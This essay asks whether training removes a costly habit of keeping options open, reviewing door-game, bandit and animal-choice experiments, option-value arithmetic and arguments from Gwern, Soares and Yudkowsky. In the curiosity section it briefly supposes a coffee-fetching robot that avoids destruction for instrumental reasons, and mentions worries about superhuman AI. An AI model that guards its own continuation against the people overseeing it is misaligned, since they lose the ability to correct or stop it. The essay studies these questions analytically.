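# Does training remove the costly habit of keeping options open?

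## Option-seeking, waste and the processes that could remove it

Option-seeking is acting to keep or gain available choices. Researchers have observed people, monkeys, rats and pigeons preferring to have a choice, and people will sometimes give up money for one. Training repeatedly adjusts many AI systems to score higher on some measure. It is not obvious whether this removes option-seeking that reduces reward, though the lower score is a reason to expect it to.

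In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) built a computer game in which the player has a fixed number of clicks and three doors. A click inside a room earns a few cents, and a click on another door moves the player there but earns nothing. In one version, a door shrinks while the player neglects it and disappears permanently after 15 clicks without a visit. Clicking on it before then restores it to full size. People do use clicks to keep doors they have little use for. Would a neural network keep doing this if it played millions of these games and an algorithm adjusted it towards higher earnings after each batch?

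Whether keeping a door open is wasteful depends partly on what the door is worth. In the first of Shin and Ariely's experiments, every room paid an average of 3 cents a click. A click spent keeping a door available therefore cost 3 cents in lost earnings and preserved access to a room that was no better, on average, than the one the player was already in. The instructions did not mention this, so players who had not yet tried the rooms had a reason to keep them available, which they would not have had if they had seen the payoff table.

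### What an option is worth

Economists worked out the value of a spare option for decisions about land. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, take a tract of wild land that a planner can develop now or leave alone for the time being. Nobody can undo development, and nobody yet knows what the wild land will turn out to be worth, though research may settle that later. A planner who has left the land alone can wait for the news and then pick the better use. Without any prospect of news, the planner can only pick the use with the better average. The difference between the two is the option value:

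option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

A and B are what the two options will yield, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the result of learning and then choosing, and the second is the result of choosing now.

Suppose an agent has two options, each independently worth 0 or 10 with equal chance. If it commits now, it gets 5 on average, whichever option it picks. If it can learn the values before choosing, it gets 10 unless both options are worth 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 7.5. The option value, meaning the average gain from being able to choose later, is therefore 2.5. An agent that gives up 1 to keep both options open comes out 1.5 ahead. An agent that gives up 4 wastes 1.5, the amount by which what it gives up exceeds the option value.

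Now suppose the two options are identical, so that whenever one is worth 10 the other is too, and the agent knows this. The better of the two is then worth the same as either one, so both terms of the formula equal 5, the option value is 0, and anything the agent pays to keep both options is waste. Keeping an option also adds nothing if it can never beat the alternative, as when A pays 10 for certain and B pays 0 or 10. Mistry and Liljeholm (2016) make a related point from psychology in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, that choosing between actions gives an agent flexible control only when the actions lead to different outcomes. The rooms in the door game did differ in how widely their payoffs varied, but players saw each payoff only after clicking, so someone who wanted only to earn as much as possible could not use that difference to choose between rooms.

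An option can still have value when its average payoff is poor. Fisher and Hanemann consider a partly hypothetical case in which wild land contains a grass related to corn, from which breeders might develop a perennial crop. The expected future benefit is $3.111 billion if the land is developed and $0.763 billion if it is preserved. Leaving the land alone for now still has an option value of $0.328 billion, because the grass might turn out to be very valuable.

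The formula never gives a negative number, since an agent that learns something can always ignore it and choose as it would have anyway. The formula also doesn't assume that the agent dislikes risk. (Some economists use "option value" for a different quantity that does depend on attitudes to risk, so *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the longer name for the value of information gained by delay.) The formula does assume that the agent will learn something before it has to choose. If it won't, delay gains nothing. In the example above, an agent that has to choose before any news arrives gets 5 whether it kept one option or two.

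The value of keeping an option open also depends on how much of the game is left. If each of the two options is a room that yields either 0 or 10 on every click for the rest of the game, the option value is 2.5 for each remaining click. A rescue always uses one click, worth 5 on average. With fifty clicks left after the rescue, a player gives up 5 to protect 125. With one click left, the player gives up 5 to protect 2.5. Because the same rescue is sensible early in the game and wasteful at the end, it is hard to infer a player's motive from the act alone.

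### Wanting options for what they bring, or for themselves

An agent's option-seeking is instrumental if it keeps choices only as far as they are likely to serve some further goal, and intrinsic if it values available choices for themselves, beyond what it expects them to yield. Shin and Ariely mention a student who cannot decide between programming and poetry and takes classes in both. The student may be taking time to find out which career would suit, or may simply hate to lose either option, and the timetable would look the same in both cases.

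Behaviour alone often cannot show whether people value a choice for itself or for what it gets them, because its instrumental value depends on things an observer does not see. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied people who could either make a decision about a project or delegate it to someone else. People might refuse to delegate because they like being in charge, but also because they dislike risk or expect the other person to choose badly or make little effort. To separate these motives, Bartling and colleagues first found the point at which each person was indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. At that point, each option amounted to a lottery with known odds and payoffs. They later asked the same people to price the two lotteries without any mention of who had decided. Anyone who put a lower price on the lottery from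 their own decision, after treating the two options as equal, must have placed some value on making the decision.

A simpler test is to charge the agent for an option that it knows is worthless. A purely instrumental option-seeker will stop paying, so an agent that keeps paying values something other than the payoff. The same reasoning applies to information. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* illustrates the instrumental view with a clairvoyant who charges $100 for a stock forecast and is worth visiting only if the forecast is expected to bring in more than $100.

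Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, came close to running this test. Their subjects could either choose between two pictures or accept one that the computer had picked. In one block of trials, the computer's picture always paid, while one of the two free-choice pictures always paid and the other never did. The subjects had learned this in a long practice phase. Choosing freely could not raise their earnings, and a mistake could lower them, yet they took the free option on 66 per cent of trials.

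The "knows it" part of the test is the hardest to establish. An agent may give up reward for a worthless option only because it hasn't learned that the option is worthless, which isn't evidence that it values options for their own sake. In the experiments in *The intrinsic value of choice*, people gave up reward to make their own decisions, and their answers suggested that they were aware of how much they were giving up. It is harder to find out what a neural network knows. An experimenter can show it that two rooms are identical, but if it still gives up reward to keep the spare room available, it may value that room or may have failed to use the information.

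Shin and Ariely ran a version of their game in which players could bring back a vanished door at no charge, so letting it go did not limit their later choices. Players still rescued doors at much the same rate, and Shin and Ariely concluded that they acted more from dislike of losing an option than from desire for flexibility. The distinction matters to psychologists, but it matters less for the question about training, since a rescue uses up a click whatever the motive.

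### How selection and training act on waste

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit some of the differences, and that these differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. An animal that spends food or time on useless alternatives will tend to leave slightly fewer descendants than one that doesn't. If the tendency is heritable, the gene variants behind it become rarer over the generations, even though nothing in the process calculates how much was wasted.

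Gradient descent works on a single network. The network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, and the designers choose an objective that scores how well it does. The algorithm uses calculus to find, for all the parameters at once, which direction of small change would improve the score. It moves each parameter a little in that direction and repeats this, often a very large number of times.

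In a game, the network is a policy: a rule that maps what the agent observes to the probabilities of its actions. Policy gradient methods adjust those probabilities according to the rewards that follow. A University of Queensland textbook gives the central result as

∇J(θ) = E[∇ ln π(s, a) · Q(s, a)]

Here J is the expected total reward and θ denotes the parameters. The term ∇ ln π(s, a) is the change in the parameters that would make action a more probable in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking it. Each action therefore moves the parameters in the direction that makes it more probable, in proportion to the reward that follows. In practice the algorithm usually subtracts a predicted reward, so actions that do worse than predicted get a negative weight. As Stanford's *Policy Gradients* course notes explain, the update then makes those actions less probable.

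A rescue in the door game is an action of this kind. If the rooms are equally good, a rescue earns 3 cents less than another click in the current room, and on average the update makes it less probable. But a single game is weak evidence of that loss. In the simplest version of the method, which Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course* describes, a win reinforces every action the player took, including useless rescues. Luck also hides small costs. In a room whose payoffs have a variance of 2.25, the total from 100 clicks has a standard deviation of 15 cents, five times the cost of a rescue. Over millions of games the luck averages out and the 3-cent loss remains, though how fast either process removes so small a waste is a separate question.

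The effect of training also depends on whether the three rooms' payoffs stay the same across the training games. If they do, the parameters can encode those payoffs, and every rescue is waste. But an early rescue can have option value when the payoffs change from game to game, and the same algorithm will then make early rescues more probable.

### What each process changes

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes learning algorithms and natural selection with one law. (The Price equation describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next.) But the shared mathematical form doesn't settle what each process changes. Evolution shaped, among other things, a reward system that makes some things pleasant and others unpleasant, and the animal then learns within its own lifetime what to do about them. The usual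 comparison between evolution and training is slightly wrong because it treats evolution as having specified the behaviour directly.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis simulated this two-level arrangement. An animal lives on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes that can contain food, and its fitness is the number of times it eats. The animal learns by trial and error to collect an internal reward, rather than learning from fitness directly. An outer search, standing in for evolution, tries 54,000 internal reward functions and keeps the one whose animals eat most. In one condition, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The winning reward function still encouraged the animals to open them, because a hungry animal received a reward of −0.01 when a box came half open and −0.05 the rest of the time. The animals therefore spent the first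 half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them, and when food appeared they had already learned how to get it.

Opening an empty box was never wasteful by the measure of the animal's own reward. Lifetime learning therefore could not have removed the habit, even if the food had never come, because it fits behaviour to the reward without changing the reward. Only the outer search could do that. It did remove some excess, since the search space included reward functions that led animals to keep both boxes open even more of the time, and those animals neglected to eat. The experiment is a toy model, with a search that was close to exhaustive, unlike evolution, and Barto and colleagues set the rate at which boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile. They also use "intrinsic" for rewards with only a distant connection to fitness, and treat that as a matter of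 degree. A taste for options could be intrinsic in a different sense, that of valuing choices for themselves, and still have spread because it helped its owners to reproduce.

Training by policy gradient usually has no such middle layer. The reward acts directly on the policy, and each update changes the probability of rescuing a particular door in a particular situation. A network can therefore learn to rescue doors early in the game and let them vanish late, without developing a general preference for keeping doors open. So the human habit is weaker evidence about trained systems than it first appears. But designers sometimes add a curiosity bonus, for instance by rewarding the agent whenever its predictions improve. Exploration that earns this bonus counts as waste, by the measure used in training, only if it loses more reward than it gains. The method also doesn't prevent a network from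 developing an internal valuation of options that works much like a liking, if the resulting behaviour scores well.

That leaves three possible answers to the question about the doors. Training may remove the drive to keep options open, because every click used on a worthless door lowers the score and gradient descent acts on that loss more directly than natural selection did. The drive may last because keeping options open usually raises reward, so training reinforces it in most of the situations the system meets. Or it may survive wherever the training objective leaves out the losses it causes, because those losses then don't lead the algorithm to change anything.

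## What people and animals give up to keep options open, and whether it is waste

People in the door game give up earnings to keep access to doors they rarely use. How much of this is a mistake depends on what they know about the rooms and how much they lose by switching. Shin and Ariely varied both over four experiments. Later researchers changed the rooms in ways that gave players better reasons to keep a door.

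### The price of a vanishing door

In the first experiment, 157 people played with 100 clicks for real money. Players whose doors stayed available whatever they did changed rooms 7.47 times on average, while players whose doors could vanish changed rooms 16.70 times. Someone who picks one room and stays in it can expect to earn about $3. The players with permanent doors earned 8 per cent less than that (roughly 24 cents), and those with vanishing doors earned 14 per cent less (roughly 42 cents).

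The average player with vanishing doors switched rooms more often than necessary to keep all three doors for the whole game. A player could keep them all by visiting the rooms in turn and spending seven clicks on each visit, including the click on the door. Each door would then go 14 clicks without a visit and get one on the fifteenth, just in time to keep it from vanishing. This takes about 14 switches in 100 clicks.

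The two groups also switched at different times. Players with permanent doors switched most in their first ten clicks, when they knew least about the rooms, while players with vanishing doors switched most in their second ten, when the doors first came close to disappearing. In the last ten clicks, the vanishing-door group still switched more than the other group (1.27 times against 0.75), although they had almost no clicks left in which to use a door.

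Shin and Ariely do not treat the 14 per cent loss as evidence of irrationality, because players need more switches to compare unfamiliar rooms when the doors can vanish. A player who wants to try each room for 15 clicks needs two switches if the doors are permanent and at least six if they can vanish.

In the second experiment, 105 people had 50 clicks each, and a click in any room was worth 6 cents on average. Some players started with no information, and some had 50 unpaid practice clicks. The rest were told that all three rooms had the same average payoff, and saw a graph of how the payoffs in each room were spread. Information reduced switching a little overall. But players whose doors could vanish still switched more than players with permanent doors, and information did not shrink that gap by a statistically detectable amount. With only 17 or 18 people in each of six groups, the experiment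 could easily have missed a moderate reduction in the gap.

The version with the graph also leaves searching as a possible explanation. Players knew how the payoffs were spread but not which room had which spread, so someone who liked steady payoffs, or occasional large ones, had a reason to look around. Shin and Ariely therefore looked for behaviour that would be hard to explain as a search. They counted how often a player went to another room, clicked there once and came straight back. This takes three clicks, two of which earn nothing, and reveals one more payoff. Players did this more often when doors could vanish, but only 0.36 times a game on average, compared with 0.07 when doors were permanent, so most players never did it.

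They also recorded when each player last visited each room. With permanent doors, players had finished with one of the three rooms by about the tenth click, whereas with vanishing doors they kept going back to all three until about the twenty-seventh. Practice made this difference larger, which counts against the idea that people hold on to doors only until they have learned enough.

Players who lose a click by switching doors don't see any money leave. In the third experiment, 86 people had 100 practice clicks before the real game, and some also paid an explicit fee of 3 cents per switch, on top of the lost click. Players again switched more when doors could vanish, averaging 13.26 switches compared with 5.36 when the doors stayed available. Those who paid the fee averaged 6.65 switches, compared with 10.8 for those who didn't, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for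 statistical significance.

Shin and Ariely say the 3-cent fee doubled the cost of a switch, because a click in a room was worth 3 cents. But their payoff table gives an average of 10 cents a click for this experiment. If the table is right, the fee raised the cost from 10 cents to 13, and it is much less surprising that people kept switching. The fall in switching of more than a third would then be a strong response to a modest rise in price.

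### Dislike of losing a door

The fourth experiment was about motive. The rooms had slightly different averages (2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents), and 91 people each played one of five versions. Players switched 6.06 times on average with permanent doors and 12.76 times with vanishing doors. In the other three versions, players could press a button to bring back a lost door and enter its room. Pressing it was free in one version, cost 6 cents in another and cost 30 cents in the third.

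When revival is free, getting into a room takes one click whether or not its door is on the screen. Players still switched 10.38 times on average, compared with 13 times when revival cost 6 cents and 12.12 times when it cost 30 cents, differences small enough to be chance. If players had been switching to keep their future choices open, they should have switched less when revival was free and more when it cost 30 cents. Shin and Ariely infer that players disliked losing doors, and compare this to the endowment effect, in which people value things more once they own them.

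The result is good evidence against the idea that players kept doors open just to stay flexible, though each version had only about 18 people. Players who never lost a door never saw the revival button, so some may have kept their doors because they were wary of a feature they had not tried.

Shin and Ariely offer a second argument from their earlier data, in which players were four times more likely to give up first on the room they knew less about. They argue that someone who wanted information would drop the better-known room, and that only attachment would make a person keep it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people click more in a room that has paid them well. The room they know least is therefore often one that paid badly at the start, and anyone trying to earn money would drop it.

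### When the rooms give people a reason

It is hard to show good judgement in the door game. Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) point out in *Foraging for Alternatives* that three separate doors suggest a real choice, and that the payoffs overlap so much that players can hardly discover that the rooms are equally good. Players would also struggle to tell the rooms apart in the fourth experiment, where the payoffs did differ. A player would need about 40 clicks in each of two rooms before a half-cent difference between them was twice the typical error from chance. Testing all three rooms this way would take more than the 100 clicks available, so a player could reasonably remain unsure for most of the game.

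If people keep doors open because they are unsure which room pays best, they should give doors up when the differences are easy to see. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) tested this in *When to Walk Away* with nine doors, 300 clicks and 32 people, whom they paid in proportion to their winnings. In one version, all nine rooms paid an average of 3 points a click. In the other, three rooms paid 1 point, three paid 3 and three paid 5. About five clicks in each of two rooms are enough to reveal a gap of 2 points, unless the payoffs are unusually scattered.

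When doors could vanish, the players finished with one to three of the nine still open if the rooms differed in value, and four to six if the rooms were all alike. They mostly dropped the bad rooms and kept the good ones.

Players with identical rooms, however, still changed rooms four times in their last ten clicks, and so lost 40 per cent of what they could have earned in that stretch. People with nine doors switched nearly three times as often in that stretch as people with three. Ejova and colleagues had expected people with nine doors to be readier to give some up, if only because keeping nine open takes more than half of all clicks. Each version had only eight players, and they varied a great deal. Even with permanent doors and identical rooms, two of the eight kept exploring to the end.

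People may also expect a room to get better or worse as they use it, an idea Neth and colleagues take from the study of how animals feed. An animal depletes a patch of berries as it eats, so it will soon need another. But many human pursuits, such as learning an instrument or a language, become more rewarding the longer a person sticks with them. Spare options are more valuable when the current one gets worse with use than when it gets better.

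In one experiment, 63 students were told about three imaginary casinos, each with three rooms and a slot machine in every room. The machines supposedly paid more the longer a player stayed in one casino, less in another, and the same amount throughout in the third. In all three, a machine would supposedly reset when the player left the room. The actual pattern of payoffs was the same in every casino, so any difference in how the students played came from what they expected.

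In the level casino, players switched 5.5 times when the rooms were permanent and 8.9 times when neglected rooms could close. Players lost an average of 55 points per switch, so the threat of closure lost them about 190 points, or between 3 and 4 per cent of a typical total. In the casino where machines supposedly ran down, people switched far more, and the threat added more switches than it did elsewhere. The extra switching is sensible if the machines really do run down, because a player who leaves a failing machine and returns later finds it restored.

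The results from the casino where machines supposedly improved are difficult for Neth and colleagues to explain. People switched less there, as they should, but the threat of closure still increased switching, by an amount not detectably different from that in the level casino. Anyone who believed that the machines improved had little reason to care about a closed room. Neth and colleagues suggest that the students may not have trusted the instructions. They add that people in real life have no guarantee that an option will never get worse, so a general wish to keep a few options open may be a good adaptation to uncertainty.

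This may well be right about where the habit comes from. But it is too broad to defend how people played in that casino, because if a player may always suspect that the rules are about to change, no rescue would ever count as waste.

### When payoffs drift

Payoffs can also change regardless of what the player does, and then a spare option is a form of insurance. Navarro, Tran and Baz (2018), in *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task*, used a game with such payoffs. In a bandit task, a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and trying one option means forgoing another. The task is "restless" if the payoffs drift. Players had six buttons and 50 clicks per game, and played three games. In the version where buttons could vanish, a counter beside each button ran down from 15 and reset whenever the player chose that button.

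Every click in this game earned points, so players who clicked to save an option gave up only the difference between that option's points and the best option's. The difference could be large, because at the start the worst buttons gave 20 points on average and the best gave 80.

The first experiment had 400 participants, and payoffs were limited to between 1 and 99 points. Players had an average of 4.6 options available over the game when payoffs were fixed, 4.9 when they drifted slowly and 5.2 when they drifted fast. All three figures are raised by the fact that no option can vanish in the first 14 clicks. People kept more options open when payoffs changed faster, as they should, but only slightly more. They also kept many open when payoffs were fixed.

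The second experiment, with 300 people, had no upper limit on payoffs. The speed of the drift made no clear difference to how many options players kept (4.7, 4.8 and 4.6). But without a limit, fast drift often lets one option become much better than the others and stay that way, which leaves a player little reason to keep the rest. So the lack of a clear difference is not much evidence against hedging.

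Navarro and colleagues also compared people with a simulated player. The simulated player used a Kalman filter, which estimates each option's average payoff and how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both as payoffs come in. It then picked each option with a probability equal to that option's chance of being the best. When options were permanent, people and the simulation chose one of the two best options about equally often, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.96, even though they had not adjusted the simulation to fit the human data.

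People's choices matched the simulated player's less closely when options could vanish. People switched more, chose good options less often, and had three or four options left at the end, while the simulated player had one or two. In the first experiment, with fixed payoffs, people chose one of the two best options on 96 per cent of their last five clicks when options were permanent and on 82 per cent when options could vanish.

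The simulated player is not ideal because it ignores the counters, and someone who plans ahead might have good reasons to save an option that it gives up. But people rarely did better than the simulation, and the situations they were saving options for seldom arose within 50 clicks.

The counters also gave some evidence about when the urge to save an option begins. It does not appear only at the last moment. Compared with the simulated player, people leaned more towards an option the lower its counter stood, and the increase was roughly steady all the way down. With six options, nothing is in danger when a counter stands at 11, yet people already treated 11 differently from 15. They responded to a known countdown as if it were a rising chance of sudden loss. (There was one exception, a burst of choices at 10, which came from people working through all six buttons in order at the start.)

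Navarro and colleagues suggest that keeping options open could be a reasonable habit, even though it does not look like a careful calculation of option value. People who know they cannot plan far ahead may do well to keep more options than they can see a use for. People may also assume that the world changes more than it does. Guo, in *Why so gloomy?*, reaches a similar idea from ordinary bandit tasks, with a model in which people assume that payoffs are unstable even when they are fixed. Someone who mistakenly believed this would be right to give something up to keep spare options.

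Average earnings in the first experiment rose with practice, from 65.5 points a click in the first game to 70.5 in the third. Players also kept fewer options open with each game, though never as few as the simulated player. They had only 150 clicks of experience, so this is weak evidence on whether the habit would disappear after thousands of games. Navarro and colleagues paid everyone a flat $1.70, and Neth and colleagues gave course credit or an hourly rate, so players in either study lost no money when they wasted points.

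### Choosing for its own sake

*Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) describes a study in which Perdue and Brown gave capuchin monkeys a task much like the door game. A monkey chose between two icons that differed in risk but gave the same reward on average. Each icon shrank when the monkey chose the other one, returned to full size when chosen, and disappeared if neglected for long enough. The monkeys periodically chose the icon they liked less, which kept it on the screen. Since the average rewards were equal, they lost no food on average by doing this and gave up only their preferred level of risk.

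A monkey in the wild has good reason to notice things that are about to disappear. Babb (2024) gives the example of an animal that can take moving prey first and come back for stationary food. Capuchins in the laboratory learn to choose in this order when they face only two such options. The same habit of taking the disappearing option first would lead a monkey to click on a shrinking icon for no benefit.

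Other animal experiments involve no threat of loss, so a dislike of losing things cannot easily explain their results. In *Freedom and knowledge*, Catania (1975) let pigeons peck for access to either two lit keys or one. With two keys, pecking either produced food after a fixed interval, and the single key produced food on the same terms. The pigeons preferred having two keys.

Pigeons might prefer two lit keys to one simply because two are more attractive, so Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for free choice over forced choice in pigeons*, used four lit keys in both arrangements. Green keys produced food and red keys produced none. One arrangement had three green keys and one red, and the other had one green and three red, so the two arrangements matched in number of keys, variety and information. The pigeons still preferred the arrangement with a choice of green keys. Goldsmith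 (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, repeated the 1975 result with hens. None of these birds gave up any food for the choice, so the experiments show a preference but don't measure how much food the birds would give up for it.

Monkeys have shown a similar preference even when the choice made no difference to what they had to do. In one study that Englund and Cronin review, monkeys had to complete a set of computer tasks and could either choose the order themselves or let the computer set it. They preferred to choose, even when the computer used the order they had picked before.

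Such a choice may still be worth something to the animal. Englund and Cronin also report that rhesus monkeys performed better on tasks they had chosen than on the same tasks when someone assigned them. They describe two polar bears that, when given access to private dens, used them only slightly more than before, yet played together more and showed less of the repetitive behaviour common in captivity. An option can apparently benefit an animal that hardly uses it, and a count of food rewards would miss this.

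People give up some reward to keep their options open, but in the free-choice experiment by Munuera and colleagues described earlier, they gave up very little. Even when the computer's picture was always rewarded, free choices were rewarded 98.9 per cent of the time, because people rarely picked the wrong picture.

Munuera and colleagues then tested a new group of 36 people, making the computer's picture give rewards more often so that choosing freely could mean giving up rewards. The better of the two free pictures gave a reward 75 per cent of the time throughout. When the computer's picture also gave a reward 75 per cent of the time, people took the free choice on 68 per cent of trials. This fell to 49 per cent when the computer's picture gave a reward 85 per cent of the time, and to 39 per cent when it gave one 95 per cent of the time. On average, people were indifferent when the computer's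 picture gave a reward about 88 per cent of the time, which is 17 per cent more rewards than they could get by choosing for themselves.

When Munuera and colleagues asked participants to estimate how often each picture paid, most answered fairly accurately, although they somewhat underestimated high chances and overestimated low ones. This made the better option's advantage look smaller than it was. The errors can't explain the whole preference for free choice, because people also favoured it when both options offered the same best chance of a payout, and they misjudged the odds to the same degree whether they or the computer picked the picture.

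About 28 per cent of the people in the first experiment behaved as if they gave weight to the worst possible outcome of a free choice, and they opted for free choice less often as mistakes became more costly. In a third experiment, the computer sometimes swapped the picture a person had picked for the other one. Swapping 30 per cent of picks reduced the preference for free choice by only 5.4 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. All the pictures in that experiment paid equally often, so choosing brought no advantage even when the computer left the pick unchanged.

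People therefore seem to have at least two motives for keeping options open, a liking for choosing and a dislike of losing options. A liking for choosing better explains why people prefer picking a picture themselves to accepting the computer's, because the free choice returns on the next trial even if they accept. It also fits the reluctance to delegate described earlier. But it doesn't explain why people keep rescuing doors that they could revive for free. Either motive can lead someone to pay for an option that will bring in no money, and the door game alone doesn't show clearly which one is responsible.

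### Which of these costs are waste

For most of these experiments, nobody has calculated the option value of what the players kept. Doing so would require finding the best possible strategy for a player who starts out knowing nothing about the payoffs, and Navarro and colleagues mention this only as future work. Shin and Ariely compare players against a strategy of entering one room and staying there, which is best only for someone who already knows that the rooms are equally good.

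If a player can revive a door for free, keeping it from disappearing gains nothing, whatever the player believes about the room behind it. Players in that version still made 4.3 more switches than players with permanent doors. At about 3 cents each, the extra switches lost them about 13 cents, or roughly 4 per cent of what they could earn. That loss was waste unless they distrusted the revival button.

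Switching rooms at the very end is almost as clear a case of waste. A player with five clicks left who moves to another room collects four payoffs instead of five. If the present room pays 3 points a click, the new one has to pay 3.75 for the player to break even. The people with nine identical rooms had already had 290 clicks to look for such a room, and none existed.

When the computer's picture paid 95 per cent of the time, people's free choices were also waste if money is the measure, because each one lost them at least a fifth of a reward on average. Someone who enjoys choosing may think the enjoyment is worth the loss, but it isn't counted in the score. The birds and the capuchins gave up no food on average, so their preference wasn't waste if food is the measure.

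Much of the other switching was sensible. In the game where rooms gave 1, 3 or 5 points, a player who moved from a middling room to one of the best with 200 clicks left would gain about 400 points, enough for more than a hundred switches at 3 points each. It is also reasonable to keep extra options when rewards drift within limits, or to hold on to other slot machines when the one in use is supposed to be running down. In the casino, the story about the machine running down was false, but the students could not have known that in advance.

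The extra switching in the first three door experiments and in the level casino is harder to classify as waste or not, and so is the saving of options whose payoffs never changed. Shin and Ariely judge players by the payoffs the experimenter set, and by that standard people with vanishing doors overpaid. Neth and colleagues judge them by what a sensible person would expect from experience outside the laboratory, where options do get worse without warning, so by their standard a player who lost money could still have behaved well.

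## The view that training removes the drive

The arguments for expecting a well-trained system not to give something up to keep useless options open come mostly from writing about curiosity, the wish to find things out whether or not the knowledge is useful. The writers don't discuss giving things up to keep options open, so applying their arguments to that habit is an inference.

The two subjects are closely related, though. A spare option is worth nothing if no new information is coming, and information is worth nothing to an agent with only one option left, because it has no decision to make. In the earlier example of two options, each worth 0 or 10, the option value of 2.5 is therefore also the value of the information to an agent that still has both options.

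### Exploring only as much as pays

The essayist Gwern, in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, argues that curiosity has no special status among the things a network can learn. The network will learn it if it raises reward in the training environment, and won't otherwise. Curiosity raises reward only if there is something new to find out, the agent can remember and use it, and enough time remains for the benefit to outweigh the effort. If any of these conditions is missing, Gwern writes, curiosity "ceases to emerge".

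Play is a similar case. A kitten pounces on pretend prey because it has to learn to hunt from scratch. A robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network, so it would not need to play.

The argument is most relevant to options when the training tasks keep changing. If the rooms in the door game have new payoffs in every training game, a network that can remember its earlier clicks will score well only by learning quickly within each game. Researchers call this meta-learning. Gwern's examples include robots that train in simulations whose details differ every time and then adapt to a real body within seconds.

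The best policy such a network could learn is the Bayes-optimal one, which earns the most on average given the mix of training games and what the agent has seen so far. An agent with this policy explores and may look curious, but according to Gwern it "places zero intrinsic value on information".

If an agent valued information for itself, strongly enough to affect its choices, then in some situation it would give up more reward than it expected the information to bring in. An otherwise identical policy that refused that trade would get more reward on average, so the first policy could not be the best one. This doesn't prove that a real network reaches the best policy, which researchers have to find out by measuring what trained agents do.

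Gwern also describes how a group of agents can explore without any of them being curious. In posterior sampling, each copy of a network picks one hypothesis about the world at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts on it without hedging until it succeeds or fails. The shared network then learns from the result. If many copies played the door game with the same three rooms, each could stay in one room and let the other doors vanish, and later copies could go straight to the best one. But if each copy had its own rooms, sharing results would help much less, because no copy could learn from the others what was behind its own doors.

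Gwern also points out that the language model GPT-4 does very well although nobody built such drives into it. This is weak evidence about keeping options open, because GPT-4 learned from text by people who had already explored a great deal, and a network can learn a drive that nobody built in.

### Doing the work of a drive without the drive

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares distinguishes three things that people confuse: curiosity as a pleasure that people value for its own sake, curiosity as a drive that evolution produced, and the behaviour of investigating surprises. A system that has to understand the world will probably need the behaviour, but that doesn't mean it will have the drive or value curiosity for its own sake.

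Soares makes the same point about survival. A robot that aims only to fetch the coffee will reject any plan that takes it in front of a truck, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch the coffee if the truck hits it.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that superhuman AI would probably be disastrous, develop the point in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would most likely estimate how useful a piece of information would be and investigate when that justified the effort.

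This seems to leave out discoveries that nobody could have predicted. Someone who pokes at an odd patch of soil out of curiosity may find buried treasure that no calculation would have led them to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind could learn from past cases that odd things are sometimes worth a look. It could then decide to investigate strange noises always and discoloured soil when doing so takes little effort, and adjust this policy as results came in. They add that human curiosity is not very well tuned to what is useful. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that thunder meant Thor was angry, and students today are often bored by the mathematics of lightning, which is far more useful.

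Their reply matters for options because people often keep an option without being able to name a use for it. A calculating agent could do this too if similar options had often been useful before, but it would give up a particular option once it knew that option was worthless.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare curiosity to a chess player's feelings about pawns. A player can win without any separate drive to protect pawns, and will probably play better by protecting them only when that helps to win.

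The queen is a clearer example, because it is the most powerful piece and losing it usually loses the game. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to protect its queen without a built-in preference for keeping it. It learned chess by playing against itself, with a reward that depended only on the result of each game, and players who lose their queens tend to lose. It can also sacrifice the queen when that wins. A program built to prefer keeping its queen regardless of the result would sometimes pass up such a sacrifice and lose games as a result.

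Chess is a favourable case for this argument. The rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a program can play millions of games against itself. An agent deciding whether to keep a supplier or a spare server has far fewer chances to learn what losing it would mean.

### From curiosity to options

Applied to options, the argument is that a purely instrumental agent can estimate an option's value and should keep the option only when that value exceeds what the agent must give up to keep it. If the estimate is right, an additional liking for options can only leave these decisions unchanged or make them worse.

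In the earlier example of two rooms, rescuing a door gives up 5 points and protects 2.5 points for each click left afterwards. An agent that calculates correctly will rescue the door if at least three clicks will remain and let it go if only one will. With two remaining, the points given up equal the option value.

Suppose the agent also likes having doors open, and values each rescue as if it earned an extra 4 points. With three or more clicks remaining, it rescues the door, as it would have anyway. With one click remaining, it compares 6.5 with 5 and rescues the door, losing 2.5 points on average. With none remaining, it compares 4 with 5 and doesn't rescue the door. This preference therefore reduces earnings only when one click remains, and never increases them.

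A liking worth only 2 points would not reduce earnings, because it would change the decision only when two clicks remained, and at that point the two choices are equally good. Training on this game would therefore not penalize such a liking, so a network could reach the best possible score and still have a slight liking for keeping options open.

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to discussing options when they write about boredom. They imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It spends a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible kind, until it expects negligible gain from another new recipe. Then it turns everything else into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that forever. It would then have no reason to keep the other recipes, though a person in its place might well want to.

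On this argument, an agent that estimates option value would not need the two human motives described earlier, the enjoyment of choosing and the dislike of losing an option.

### Unnecessary drives and removed drives

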